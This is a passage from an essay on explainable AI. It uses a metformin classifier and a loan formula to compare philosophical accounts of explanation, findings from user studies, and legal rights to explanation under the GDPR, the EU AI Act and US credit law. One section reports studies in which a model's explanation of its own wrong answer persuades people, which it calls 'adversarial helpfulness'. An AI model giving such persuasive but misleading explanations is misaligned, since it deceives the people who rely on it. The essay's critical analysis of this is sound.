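A developer could build a program for which one equation explained both the patient's drug concentration and the program's flag. Suppose the program received the patient's dose rate (R) and clearance (CL), calculated the concentration as C = R/CL, and flagged anything above 3 mg per litre. If the patient's kidneys cleared the drug so slowly that the real concentration was 4 mg per litre, the program would calculate the same value from the recorded clearance. The equation explains both only if the quantities in the program correspond to the real dose rate, clearance and concentration,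 the program combines them as the body does, and the flag depends on the result. The hospital's record also has to be right, or the equation may explain a flag for a danger that doesn't exist.

Halving the dose would distinguish the two models. The patient's real concentration would fall to 2, and the new model would no longer raise a flag. The original model has no input for the dose, so it would still raise one.

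Pharmacology may still have influenced the original model's training. If doctors judged metformin unsafe for past patients because they knew that the drug builds up, their knowledge helped raise the kidney weight to 3. But training would have produced the same weight if the doctors had only memorised the rule on the label, because they would have made the same judgements.

A model can also predict the world well without learning how the world works. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes an experiment in which Vafa and others trained models on the orbits of planets. The models predicted the planets' paths accurately, but tests showed that they had consistently failed to learn Newtonian mechanics. Similarly, attention patterns in models of single cells reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than the causal pathways by which genes regulate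 one another. Models of proteins did better, since researchers found features in them that matched known binding sites.

Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability research is about the model, not the world. So even a perfectly faithful account of the orbit models wouldn't explain why planets move as they do. Researchers who want to learn a mechanism by studying a model first need evidence that the model contains it.

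### Why deduction isn't enough

The clearance equation also works backwards. If a laboratory measures 4 mg per litre in a patient who absorbs 0.5 mg a minute, a doctor can deduce the clearance:

$$CL = \frac{R}{C} = \frac{0.5 \text{ mg/min}}{0.004 \text{ mg/ml}} = 125 \text{ ml/min}$$

This argument uses the same law and true premises, so it meets Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions. It is also a good way to predict the clearance, but the drug level isn't why the kidneys are slow. The standard example of this objection is a flagpole. Given the angle of the sun, we can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the shadow, but only the first deduction is an explanation.

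Another objection is that the DN model lets in irrelevant premises. The philosopher Wesley Salmon imagined a man, John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who regularly takes them becomes pregnant, so it follows that Jones won't. The deduction is sound, but the pills are not the reason he won't become pregnant.

Medicine also has many regularities that hold only for some patients. Hempel's inductive-statistical model covers these by requiring the premises to make the outcome highly probable instead of certain. Suppose lactic acidosis develops in 1 in 100 patients like the invented one, but in only 1 in 10,000 with healthy kidneys. If this patient develops it, the model can't explain why, because 1% is far from a high probability, even though the patient's impaired kidneys made lactic acidosis a hundred times more likely.

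Salmon's statistical-relevance model drops the demand for a high probability. A factor C helps to explain why a member of group A has property B if it makes a difference to the probability:

$$P(B \mid A, C) \neq P(B \mid A)$$

The pills make no difference to a man's chance of pregnancy, so Salmon's model leaves them out of the explanation. Patients at the hospital's kidney clinic are more likely to have a high metformin level, because slow filtration is far more common there than in the rest of the hospital. But if attending the clinic makes no further difference once we know a patient's filtration rate, the explanation can divide patients by filtration rate and ignore the clinic. Oddly, on this model the same facts explain why one patient develops lactic acidosis and why another with the same features doesn't.

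Probabilities still don't show what causes what. Perhaps slow filtration leads doctors to send patients to the clinic and also raises their drug levels. Or perhaps something at the clinic slows patients' filtration, which raises their drug levels. Both accounts predict that clinic attendance is correlated with high drug levels overall, but not among patients with the same filtration rate.

Salmon tried to supply what was missing with his causal-mechanical model of 1984, in which explaining an event means tracing the physical processes and interactions that led to it. A real causal process can carry a mark, as a moving baseball carries a scuff. A moving shadow is not a real causal process, because a change to its edge disappears unless someone keeps making it. An explanation of the patient's drug level would follow metformin from the gut into the blood and out through the kidneys.

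Tracing a process doesn't show which of its features matter. Jones's pills, for example, do dissolve and enter his blood. Even if someone could trace every molecule of metformin, the trace would leave out the important fact that countless different paths through the body lead to the same concentration. The equation covers all of those paths at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about tracing the molecules in a gas.

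Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher kept the idea that explanations are arguments, but added that good ones unify many different facts by deriving them from the same few patterns of argument. C = R/CL, for example, applies to drugs other than metformin, with only the names and numbers changed. Kitcher used this idea to rule out backward explanations. We can infer kidney function from a drug level only in people who take the drug, but we can trace it to age, disease and injury in everyone. We can therefore drop the first pattern and still derive the same facts.

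That reply fails when derivations in both directions are equally general. Astronomers can use Newton's laws to derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, or the reverse, with the same kinds of premises. Most people would say that only the first derivation is an explanation.

James Woodward's interventionist account requires an explanation to include a generalisation that shows how the explanandum would change if someone changed the explanans and nothing else that affects the explanandum. This requirement gives explanation a direction. Dialysis removes metformin from the blood, which adds to the patient's clearance and lowers the drug level. A larger dose raises the drug level but doesn't change clearance, so clearance explains the level and not the reverse. Similarly, Jones still wouldn't become pregnant if he stopped taking his pills, so the pills don't explain why he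 isn't pregnant. The generalisation can have exceptions, so the approximations of pharmacology are good enough.

Posner and colleagues regard these accounts as emphasising different aspects of a good explanation, rather than as successive replacements. The metformin derivation supports that view. It is a deduction, it fits a pattern that covers many drugs, it outlines a physical process, and it shows a doctor what to change. The backward derivation is also a deduction, but it does not fully have the other three merits.

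### Studies, mechanisms and theories of learning

The word "scientific" is also ambiguous when applied to explanations of AI. In the Explanation Ontology, a scientific explanation cites studies. For Hempel, it derives the phenomenon being explained from laws, and for Salmon, it traces the phenomenon's causes. The ontology's definition and the philosophers' definitions don't always apply to the same explanations, as the FDA's notice shows.

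The equation predicts that a patient with half the normal filtration rate has twice the normal drug level, but it doesn't predict whether that level is harmful. The FDA reviewed medical studies, including one of 51,675 patients in a Swedish register, and concluded that metformin is safe for patients with mildly impaired kidneys and for some with moderate impairment. It then had manufacturers relax their labels, although the equation hadn't changed.

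Conversely, a study can establish an effect without explaining how it comes about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a randomised trial that shows that a drug causes recovery but not how the drug works. Philosophers who favour mechanistic explanations want to know which parts are involved and what steps they go through. Some call even the original Hodgkin-Huxley model of nerve signals a "mechanism sketch" because it left out the molecules that open and close channels in the cell membrane. By that standard, the clearance equation is a sketch too, because it doesn't describe how the kidneys remove substances.

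The studies are better evidence about safety than the equation for a patient like those studied. But a doctor can use the mechanism to reason about an unusual patient, as with the reason for the tetracycline rule.

Scientific explanations can also be about learning systems themselves. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, argues that researchers have paid too little attention to these theoretical explanations. They include explanations of generalisation (why a model does well on cases it wasn't trained on), optimisation (why training finds good parameters) and expressivity (what a type of model can represent).

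The metformin classifier is simple enough to illustrate all three:

- **Generalisation:** a model with four parameters can't memorise thousands of patients, which helps to explain why it does about as well on new patients of the same kind.
- **Optimisation:** the quantity that training minimises in a logistic regression normally has a single lowest point, so training reaches the same weights from any starting point.
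- **Expressivity:** a weighted sum can't flag patients who are either over 75 or heavy drinkers while passing those who are both or neither, so no amount of training could produce that rule.

These explanations rest on mathematics and contain no pharmacology. They would apply just as well if the three features described loan applicants.

Räz sorts explanations by what they explain and what they use to explain it. Either can be the system in the world, the data sampled from it, the trained model, the function from inputs to outputs that the model computes, or the training procedure. A process description of the metformin flag uses the model to explain an output. An account of why the model's flags depend only on filtration could use the model and its training to explain the function.

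Someone might also use a model to understand the world. The explanandum is then the data or the system in the world, and the model has to be part of the explanans. Räz notes that otherwise the explanation would not involve machine learning. The derivation of the patient's drug level does not involve it, even if the hospital prints the derivation beside the flag.

### Do XAI explanations meet a scientific standard?

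Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) argue in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that explanations in XAI don't need to appeal to general laws. People usually ask about a particular decision or a particular trained model, so the answer has to appeal at most to causal relationships among the model's variables. They call this an everyday explanation. However, Hempel's models of scientific explanation also covered particular events, such as one patient's recovery from an infection, so asking about a single case doesn't make an explanation any less scientific. It matters more that the question is about a model rather than about medicine.

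Mittelstadt and colleagues are more convincing when they compare surrogates, such as the ones LIME builds, to scientific models. Newtonian physics is accurate enough for most engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales, and an engineer who knows this can use it safely. They argue that a surrogate is likewise useful only to people who know where it stops being accurate, and that XAI researchers generally avoid the work of finding out.

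In *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* (2021), a paper on medical AI, Durán complains that people have long treated classifications as explanations. He thinks a scientific explanation should have an explanans (what explains), an explanandum (what is explained) and a relation that links them, whichever philosophical theory one prefers. For example, if a model classes metformin as unsafe for a patient and the doctor asks why it is unsafe, "because the model classed it as unsafe" only repeats the classification. A second model that agreed might make the classification more credible, but it wouldn't explain why the drug is unsafe for this patient.

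Other philosophers have taken the interventionist account as a standard for XAI, and Räz cites Buijsman's discussion of it. On this account, explaining an output requires a generalisation that covers the actual case and at least one case with a different output. "The model flags exactly the patients with filtration below 30" qualifies. A saliency map falls short because it marks filtration as important without showing which values raise the flag. A single counterfactual is a borderline case. "With filtration at 80, the model would not have flagged metformin" is true, but a doctor has to guess where between 25 and 80 the flag disappears.

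An explanation can meet this standard even if it reverses cause and effect in the world. Suppose a program estimates a patient's clearance of a drug from the drug level. The drug level explains the program's output, because changing that input changes the estimate, but in the body the clearance explains the drug level. An explanation can therefore have the form a philosopher of science would ask for and still explain only the program.

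Afroogh and colleagues set a harder test, asking that scientific explanations connect a model's predictions to theories about the real world and make "intuitive sense to domain experts". They put XAI's "explanations" in quotation marks partly because the explanations may not meet scientific standards. They also cite Hoffman's review of 34 XAI systems, selected from 165 articles, which found that most of the systems gave shallow explanations.

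The review only weakly supports the claim that XAI fails as science. It sorted explanations into seven categories, such as showing a system's successes, diagnosing its failures and letting users interact with it. As Afroogh and colleagues describe them, these categories measure how well an explanation helps people make sense of a system, not whether it agrees with laws or mechanisms in the domain. Intuitive sense is also a poor sign of truth, as the discredited story about bacteria eating glucose shows.

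A pluralist can reply that there is no single scientific standard that explanations must meet. Räz holds that there are different notions of interpretability and of explanation, and that the two sets don't correspond neatly. For example, the metformin score formula holds for a single program, so it isn't a law of nature and can't serve as one in a DN explanation. An interventionist can accept it as an explanation, because it correctly predicts what would happen to the flag if someone changed the inputs.

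Pluralism doesn't make every explanation acceptable, though. Räz warns that explanations lose objectivity if they depend entirely on the recipient or if they aren't true, although he thinks neither problem is fully avoidable. The score formula wouldn't explain the danger to the patient under any of the accounts, because changing its weights wouldn't affect the drug in the patient's blood.

### Generating explanations from theories and models

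Expert systems could give deep explanations only if someone had supplied the science behind their rules, as Swartout did for his digitalis advisor. A more general approach starts with Overton's doctoral thesis, *Explanation in Science*, which tries to organize what he calls a "striking diversity" of philosophical accounts. *A general framework for scientifically inspired explanations in AI* (Tuckey, Russo and Broda, 2020) turns his scheme into a design for programs that explain AI systems.

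Overton places both the explanans and the explanandum at one of five levels. Data are records of measurements or observations. Entities are the particular things people observe, and kinds are the categories those things belong to. A model describes how things of some kind behave, and a theory is a more general account from which scientists build models. The table applies these levels to the two sides of the metformin case and to an experiment Tuckey and colleagues use, in which students add sulphuric acid to water.

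| Level | Acid in water | The patient's drug level | The classifier's flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Matter consists of atoms and molecules, which react | The amount of a substance changes only by what enters and what leaves | Training minimises a measure of error |
| Model | pH = -log[H⁺] | C = R/CL | The score formula and the cut-off |
| Kind | Water, sulphuric acid, hydrogen ions | Metformin, kidneys | Logistic regression |
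| Entity | The molecules and ions in this beaker | This patient's kidneys and the metformin in their blood | The program running at the hospital |
| Data | The reading on the pH meter | A measured level of 4 mg per litre | The inputs 1, 1 and 0, and the output 0.88 |

An explanation links two entries in a column, which gives 25 possible forms. Suppose the students ask why the pH fell from 7 to 5. "Because there are more hydrogen ions in the solution" explains data in terms of entities. "Because pH = -log[H⁺]" explains the same data in terms of a model, and implies that the concentration of hydrogen ions rose a hundredfold. A student who isn't satisfied can keep asking why and move up to the theory. MYCIN's WHY command also moved up, but it stopped at the program's goals.

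Tuckey and colleagues apply the scheme to the AI system rather than to its subject matter. When a user asks "Why is this a cat?", they treat the system's classification of the image as the explanandum. The levels therefore contain neurons, network architectures, activation formulas and gradient descent, but nothing about animals. In the metformin table, their approach would fill in only the last column. It produces a process description with the structure of a scientific explanation.

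Tuckey and colleagues give two implementations, one for a neural network and one for a program that solves problems in the logic language Prolog. Most of the answers either explain one neuron's activation by pointing to the neurons in the previous layer or print the formula that produced it. They concede that such answers don't help users to trust a result, and say they aim to let people get information about how the system functions. The two examples show that the scheme can fit very different programs, but they aren't evidence that a user who asks about the cat will understand the answer.

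Other systems write explanations of scientific facts in ordinary language. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (Valentino and Freitas, 2022) examines collections of explanations that researchers use to build and test these systems. Most of the explanations referred to mechanisms or direct causes, as Salmon would expect, but definitions and classifications seemed just as important. For instance, to apply a law about metals to a sample of mercury, an explanation has to state that mercury is a metal. Some general statements also recurred across many explanations, roughly as Kitcher's account predicts, although nobody had designed the collections to have this pattern.

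People find it harder to agree on what type of explanation a sentence gives. In *Emerging categories in scientific explanations*, Magnifico and Barbu (2025) took 340 explanatory sentences from papers, mostly in biotechnology and biophysics, and found six categories: causation, mechanistic causation, contrast, correlation, function and practical choice. They then had 120 people sort the sentences, and kept the best 272. The sorters disagreed significantly over similar categories, such as causation and mechanistic causation. Agreement reached 0.667, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, only after Magnifico and Barbu merged the six categories into three. A benchmark that scored systems on whether they gave a mechanism or only a cause would therefore need much clearer definitions than these sorters had.

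A more basic weakness is that the usual ways of judging generated explanations can accept ones that reverse cause and effect. According to Valentino and Freitas, research in this area often describes a valid explanation only as supporting evidence or as statements that entail the answer. This is close to Hempel and Oppenheim's standard, which has the same problem. Suppose a system explains a patient's low clearance by citing the dose, the high drug level and the equation. The explanation would pass because the statements are true and entail the answer, even though the low clearance causes the high drug level. A better test would also check whether the system predicts that clearance stays the same if the patient takes twice the dose.

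## Which type do users need, and which does the law require?

People use explanations to debug a system, decide whether to rely on an output, learn about a subject or contest a decision, and the best explanation for one of these tasks may be useless for another. A pharmacology student needs to know the causal direction of the clearance equation. That information isn't needed by an engineer who wants to know why the metformin model flags healthy patients, or by a patient who suspects that the hospital has the wrong laboratory result on file.

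### Finding faults and predicting outputs

To debug a model, users need a process description, or at least something that shows what the model responds to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested this in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, the paper that introduced LIME. They had deliberately trained the classifier in Zerilli's example to tell wolves from huskies by the snow, and they showed ten of its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 named snow as something it might be using. After LIME marked the parts of each picture that had influenced the prediction, only 3 trusted it and 25 named the snow. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from seeing the pictures a second time.

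Users who can't repair a system may still need to predict what it will do. In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) showed over 200 people examples of a system's inputs and outputs, with explanations generated automatically from its decision tree, and then tested how well each person understood it. Explanations of why the system had done something led to better understanding and more trust. Explanations of why it had not done something else led to lower understanding, though people still performed adequately.

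This is a little surprising, since Miller's survey found that people who ask why something happened usually have an unspoken alternative in mind. One possible reason is that a "why not" answer describes a path the tree did not take, so the reader has to work out the path it did take. For the metformin tree, "it didn't pass the patient because filtration wasn't 30 or above" is harder to read than "it flagged the patient because filtration was below 30". People may prefer to ask contrastive questions without learning most from contrastive answers.

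People who get no explanation tend to make up their own. Mueller and colleagues describe a six-week office trial by Tullio and others (2007) in which displays outside four managers' doors showed a statistical model's estimates of how interruptible each manager was. Nobody told the eight staff members how the system worked. Some believed that the managers controlled the displays or that the system followed a few simple rules, and contrary evidence didn't reliably correct them. Only three participants came to believe that the system was statistical.

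### Which type persuades auditors?

The best-known comparison of process descriptions with justifications is an experiment from the end of the expert-system period. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) gave 20 practising auditors the conclusions of a simulated system that had examined a company's accounts. The explanations were traces, strategic explanations and justifications, similar to Southwick's three kinds. The justifications gave the reason behind each step, much like his deep explanations.

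According to Mueller and colleagues, the auditors rated their belief in six conclusions before and after reading one of these explanations. The explanations made the conclusions more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes the most. The auditors preferred traces and justifications to strategic explanations, and spent longer reading them.

The result makes sense for auditors, who have to defend their conclusions to other people and couldn't give a client "the system applied rule 14" as a reason. But the experiment measured belief, and stronger belief is an improvement only if the conclusion is right. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply to other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In those fields, an explanation that persuades people of a wrong conclusion could do a lot of damage.

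Two features of the design also limit the comparison. According to Mueller and colleagues, the auditors chose which type of explanation to see, so they may have asked for a justification when they were already open to persuasion. Ye and Johnson also wrote the output themselves, so there was no working expert system that a trace could misdescribe. A designer can learn from the experiment which type of text persuades auditors, but not what happens when a persuasive text is false about the system.

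### What do doctors ask for?

Doctors said they wanted explanations from computer systems long before most of them had such a system. In a survey published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe questioned 85 physicians on a medical computing course and 61 medical school faculty members who weren't taking it. Mueller and colleagues report that the physicians strongly wanted systems to explain their advice, to suit the explanation to the reader and to reason as much like a physician as possible. They didn't think a system had to be perfectly accurate. The survey measured attitudes, so it doesn't show that the explanations would have helped.

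Chari and colleagues looked more closely at which types clinicians use. They held a panel with three diabetes specialists to find out what help doctors need when applying treatment guidelines. They then built a prototype and watched clinicians use it to work through a complex patient's case. Everyday and contextual explanations were needed more than half the time. The everyday ones were mostly "clinical pearls", short pieces of advice that doctors pick up from experience. The contextual ones brought in the rest of the patient's condition.

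The other types were useful for narrower tasks. When the clinicians were planning treatment, a trace could show which steps of the guideline led to a drug recommendation. When they were criticising a plan, they needed studies that supported the drug and counterfactuals that let them edit the patient's details to see whether the advice changed. Contrastive explanations helped them compare one drug with another.

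For the metformin flag, an everyday explanation might be "I'd be careful with this drug in anyone with kidneys this slow", and a contextual one might be "This patient was in hospital with dehydration last week, so the kidneys may recover". Both are about the patient, and the classifier has no input for dehydration. If the diabetes study is typical, giving doctors only a process description will leave out much of what they want to know.

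The study is small, though, and Chari and colleagues don't say how many clinicians took part in the second stage. They observed which explanations the clinicians used and asked for, but didn't test whether those explanations led to better treatment. Doctors may seldom ask for a trace because they rarely need one, or because they haven't yet seen the system fail.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

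To decide whether to rely on an output, a person needs help telling right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. People relied more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect, when it gave an explanation. They relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or the explanation contradicted itself.

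Accepting more of a system's answers, both right and wrong, can be good or bad overall, depending on how often the system is right. Suppose a doctor accepts 80% of a system's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones without explanations, and 90% and 60% with them. Suppose also that each case has only two possible answers, so a doctor who rejects a wrong answer gets the case right.

| System's accuracy | Doctor's correct decisions per 100 cases, without explanations | With explanations |
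|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64 + 12 = 76 | 72 + 8 = 80 |
| 60% | 48 + 24 = 72 | 54 + 16 = 70 |

In each sum, the first number counts the right answers the doctor accepts and the second counts the wrong ones the doctor rejects. If the system has accuracy a, explanations help when the extra right answers outnumber the extra wrong ones:

$$0.1a > 0.2(1 - a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad a > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

A doctor who accepted every answer without reading anything would also get 80 cases right, so the gain in the first row may not come from better judgment. Any experiment that reports only an improvement in decisions has this problem, because the improvement may come from obeying a good system. To show that explanations help people judge, researchers have to report results separately for the system's right and wrong answers.

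Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Palta and others and by Fan and others, reporting that people often find a model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer is wrong. Ajwani and others (2025) call this "adversarial helpfulness", meaning that the explanation makes a wrong answer look right. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that the reader's expertise matters. Technical terms may convince a patient, while a doctor who reads the same text notices the flawed reasoning.

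Explanations don't always change behaviour, however. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people arranging nurses' shifts saw an AI system's advice with or without explanations. Eye-tracking showed that when explanations were shown, people spent significantly more time looking at the area containing them and significantly less looking at the shift plan. Four participants said explanations made them more willing to act on the advice or raised their trust. But explanations had no significant effect on how much of the advice people accepted, how confident they were or how they scored the system on questionnaires, including one about trust.

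The study interprets this as shallow reading and compares it to the effect of "placebic" explanations, which reassure people simply by being there. The evidence for that is weak. A placebic explanation should raise trust, and the trust scores didn't rise significantly. Careful readers who checked the explanations and found nothing wrong might also have accepted the same amount of advice. The eye-tracking result is probably more worrying, because time spent on an explanation reduced the time spent on the plan, where a scheduler would have found any mistake.

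This suggests that when users are deciding whether to rely on an output, the best explanation points to evidence outside the system. For example, a doctor can quickly look up both facts in "The filtration rate is 25, and the label rules out metformin below 30." But "The patient's overall profile suggests elevated risk" gives the doctor nothing to check, even if it fairly summarizes what the model did.

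### Testing whether people learned the subject

When the aim is to learn about the domain, researchers can test the learner on new problems. Mueller and colleagues describe an experiment by Williams and others (2016) on a system that collected learners' explanations of mathematics problems, asked later learners to rate them, and used machine learning to choose which ones to show next. After collecting explanations from 150 people, Williams and others randomly assigned another 524 to see explanations the system had chosen, explanations it had rejected, explanations written by instructors, or none. They measured how much each person's accuracy improved, including on new problems, and found that the system picked out helpful explanations.

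The explanations were about mathematics, and the students didn't need to know how the system chose them. A medical student who wants to understand metformin is in a similar position. A student who understands it should be able to work out what to do about another drug that the kidneys clear, and a trace of the classifier wouldn't help with that.

### A refused phone contract

A person who wants to contest a decision may have a legal right to an explanation, and most of the leading cases are about credit. To compare the rules, suppose that a lender uses the metformin formula with three new features:

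$$z = -2 + 3(\text{missed payment}) + 1(\text{under a year in job}) + 0.5(\text{recent credit application})$$

The lender refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default is 0.5 or more. An applicant has missed a payment and just started a job, but hasn't applied for credit elsewhere. The formula puts her probability of default at 0.88, so the lender refuses her. Her income is also low for the loan she wants, but the formula doesn't use income.

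The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, considered what this means in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't given her meaningful information, but it was still unclear what the company had to provide.

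The Court ruled on 27 February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

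This is a demand for a short process description that is faithful to the system, and a counterfactual is one acceptable form. Sending only the lender's formula probably wouldn't meet this demand, because the formula is faithful but most applicants couldn't use it. "We refused you because your income is low for this loan" wouldn't meet it either. That statement is easy to read, true of the applicant and a sensible ground for refusing a loan, but it doesn't describe the procedure the lender applied.

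An applicant who reads the sentence about income can't tell that it is false about the system. The Court's ruling offers some protection. A company that claims a trade secret must still give the disputed information to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. The authority or court can then compare the explanation with the system, but this will rarely happen unless the applicant already suspects something.

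The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to decisions based solely on automated processing. A company can't always avoid them by having a person sign the refusal or by buying the score from another company. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. It is less clear whether the rules cover the metformin flag, because a doctor makes the final decision, but they may still apply in a hospital where doctors follow every flag.

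### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, adds a right for people affected by decisions that others base on an AI system's output. They can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The deployer, such as the bank that uses the system, must provide the explanation, not the company that built it. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Assessing loan applications is one of the high-risk uses (Euronews, *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025). The metformin model would probably fall outside Article 86, because the Act generally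 treats medical software as a regulated product under a different annex.

Article 86 therefore requires more than a description of the model. Suppose a loan officer saw the 0.88, looked at the file and refused the applicant because of her income. An explanation of the formula would be faithful to the model but would leave out the officer's reason. The sentence about income would now be true of the decision. If the officer instead refuses everyone the model rates at 0.5 or more, the sentence is false again. To explain the system's role, the bank has to say which of these happened.

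It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended it that summer with a law called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment moves the obligations for Annex III systems to December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. However, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the general date hasn't changed and only certain obligations and categories of system get more time. Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the Act, whereas the proposed delay was for Chapter III, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

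Read literally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. A bank could object that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so the article has no high-risk systems to apply to until 2 December 2027. Both readings seem possible, so a borrower who wants an explanation in late 2026 would be safer relying on the GDPR where it covers the decision.

### Four reasons at most

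US credit law is older and more specific. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, entitle an applicant to the specific principal reasons for a refusal. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can simply write "length of employment".

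This rule is strict about whether an explanation is faithful but very loose about whether the reader understands it. The sentence about income would break the rule because the formula never scored income. Sending the whole formula would probably break it too, because the formula doesn't pick out the principal reasons.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. Both select the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with an average. The first uses the average among applicants who only just passed, and the second uses the average among all applicants. Both methods are feature attributions, but their baselines differ, so the applicant's letter can list different reasons depending on which is used.

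With this formula, the people who only just pass have no missed payment, a new job and a recent credit application, so their terms are 0, 1 and 0.5. The applicant's are 3, 1 and 0, so she does worse than them only on the missed payment. Now suppose she is compared with the average for all applicants, of whom 10% have missed a payment, 40% have a new job and 20% have recently applied for credit. The differences are 2.7, 0.6 and -0.1, the same as the Shapley values for the metformin patient. With this comparison, the letter could list length of employment as a second reason.

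That second reason could mislead her. If she stays in the job for a year and reapplies while the missed payment is still on her record, her probability is 0.73 and the lender refuses her again. The law allows the lender to list length of employment because it affected her score, but a counterfactual would have shown that it could never have changed the decision.

The table compares the three rules for a lender that follows the formula automatically or whose staff always do what it indicates.

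| Rule | The formula alone | "Your income is low for this loan" | A better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | Probably fails, because most people can't follow it | Fails, because the lender didn't apply this reason | "We used your payments, time in your job and credit applications. Without the missed payment, we would have approved you." |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably fails, because it leaves out the system's role in the procedure | Fails, because income wasn't an element of the decision | "Our system rated you as high-risk because of a missed payment. Staff refuse everyone with that rating." |
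| US credit law | Probably fails, because it doesn't identify the principal reasons | Fails, because the formula didn't score income | "Missed payment." |

None of these rules requires a scientific explanation. The lender doesn't have to show why people who miss one payment tend to miss more. It could meet its duty to explain by accurately describing a lending rule that makes no sense, though other laws might forbid that lending rule.

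### Is a counterfactual enough to contest a decision?

The Court suggested that a counterfactual might be intelligible enough, but also said that the explanation must help the person challenge the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR separately gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask whether counterfactuals are adequate for contesting decisions and are mostly pessimistic.

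They define contestability as giving a person information to use as a basis for demanding that someone revoke a decision. The information doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong. It only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to set off a review. They distinguish this from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. (They also use "justification" for a third purpose, showing that it is defensible to use the model at all, which is a much broader sense of the word.)

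One counterfactual will rarely serve both recourse and contesting a decision. "Without the missed payment, we would have approved you" is useful for recourse, because the applicant can pay on time from now on, but it gives her no reason to contest the decision unless she never missed a payment. A useful counterfactual for recourse changes something she can control, while one for contesting often changes something she can't, such as her race, sex or age, because the lender may have no right to use it.

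This also means the smallest change may be the wrong one to report. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a man called Kenji would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. The second counterfactual gives him a reason to complain, even if some measure of distance makes the extra year the smaller change. An employer who wanted to avoid trouble could send only the first. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for choosing, from many true explanations, the ones that suit the organisation.

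Asking about one forbidden feature at a time isn't enough either. It could be that changing a woman's race wouldn't get her an interview and changing her sex wouldn't, but changing both would. The model doesn't need to be complicated for this to happen. Suppose it adds 1 point for being white and 1 for being a man, and she is 1.5 points short. With k yes-or-no features, the number of combinations to check is

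$$2^k - 1$$

which is 3 for two features and 1,023 for ten.

Even the right counterfactual may need other evidence. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. "With a better result on the test, you would have got an interview" would show that the test mattered. He would still have to show that his illness caused the bad result and that it had little bearing on the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same result and counterfactual might have no such reports.

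A harder case for counterfactuals is a model that has no input for race but uses postcodes, in a city where postcodes largely reveal race. Huang and Grote mention this kind of indirect discrimination only in a note, but it seems to be one of the most serious objections to relying on counterfactuals. Nobody can change the applicant's race and rerun the model, and if race were added as an unused input, the result would always be that it made no difference. The applicant would have to ask whether a different postcode would have changed the decision, then use other data to show that her postcode indicates race.

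A person can also argue that a reasonable pattern doesn't apply to them. In another invented case, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that he wouldn't be if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable in general because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. To contest the prediction, he needs both the counterfactual, which shows what the model relied on, and a scientific explanation of why the prediction is wrong for him. He probably won't have the scientific explanation unless he knows some medicine.

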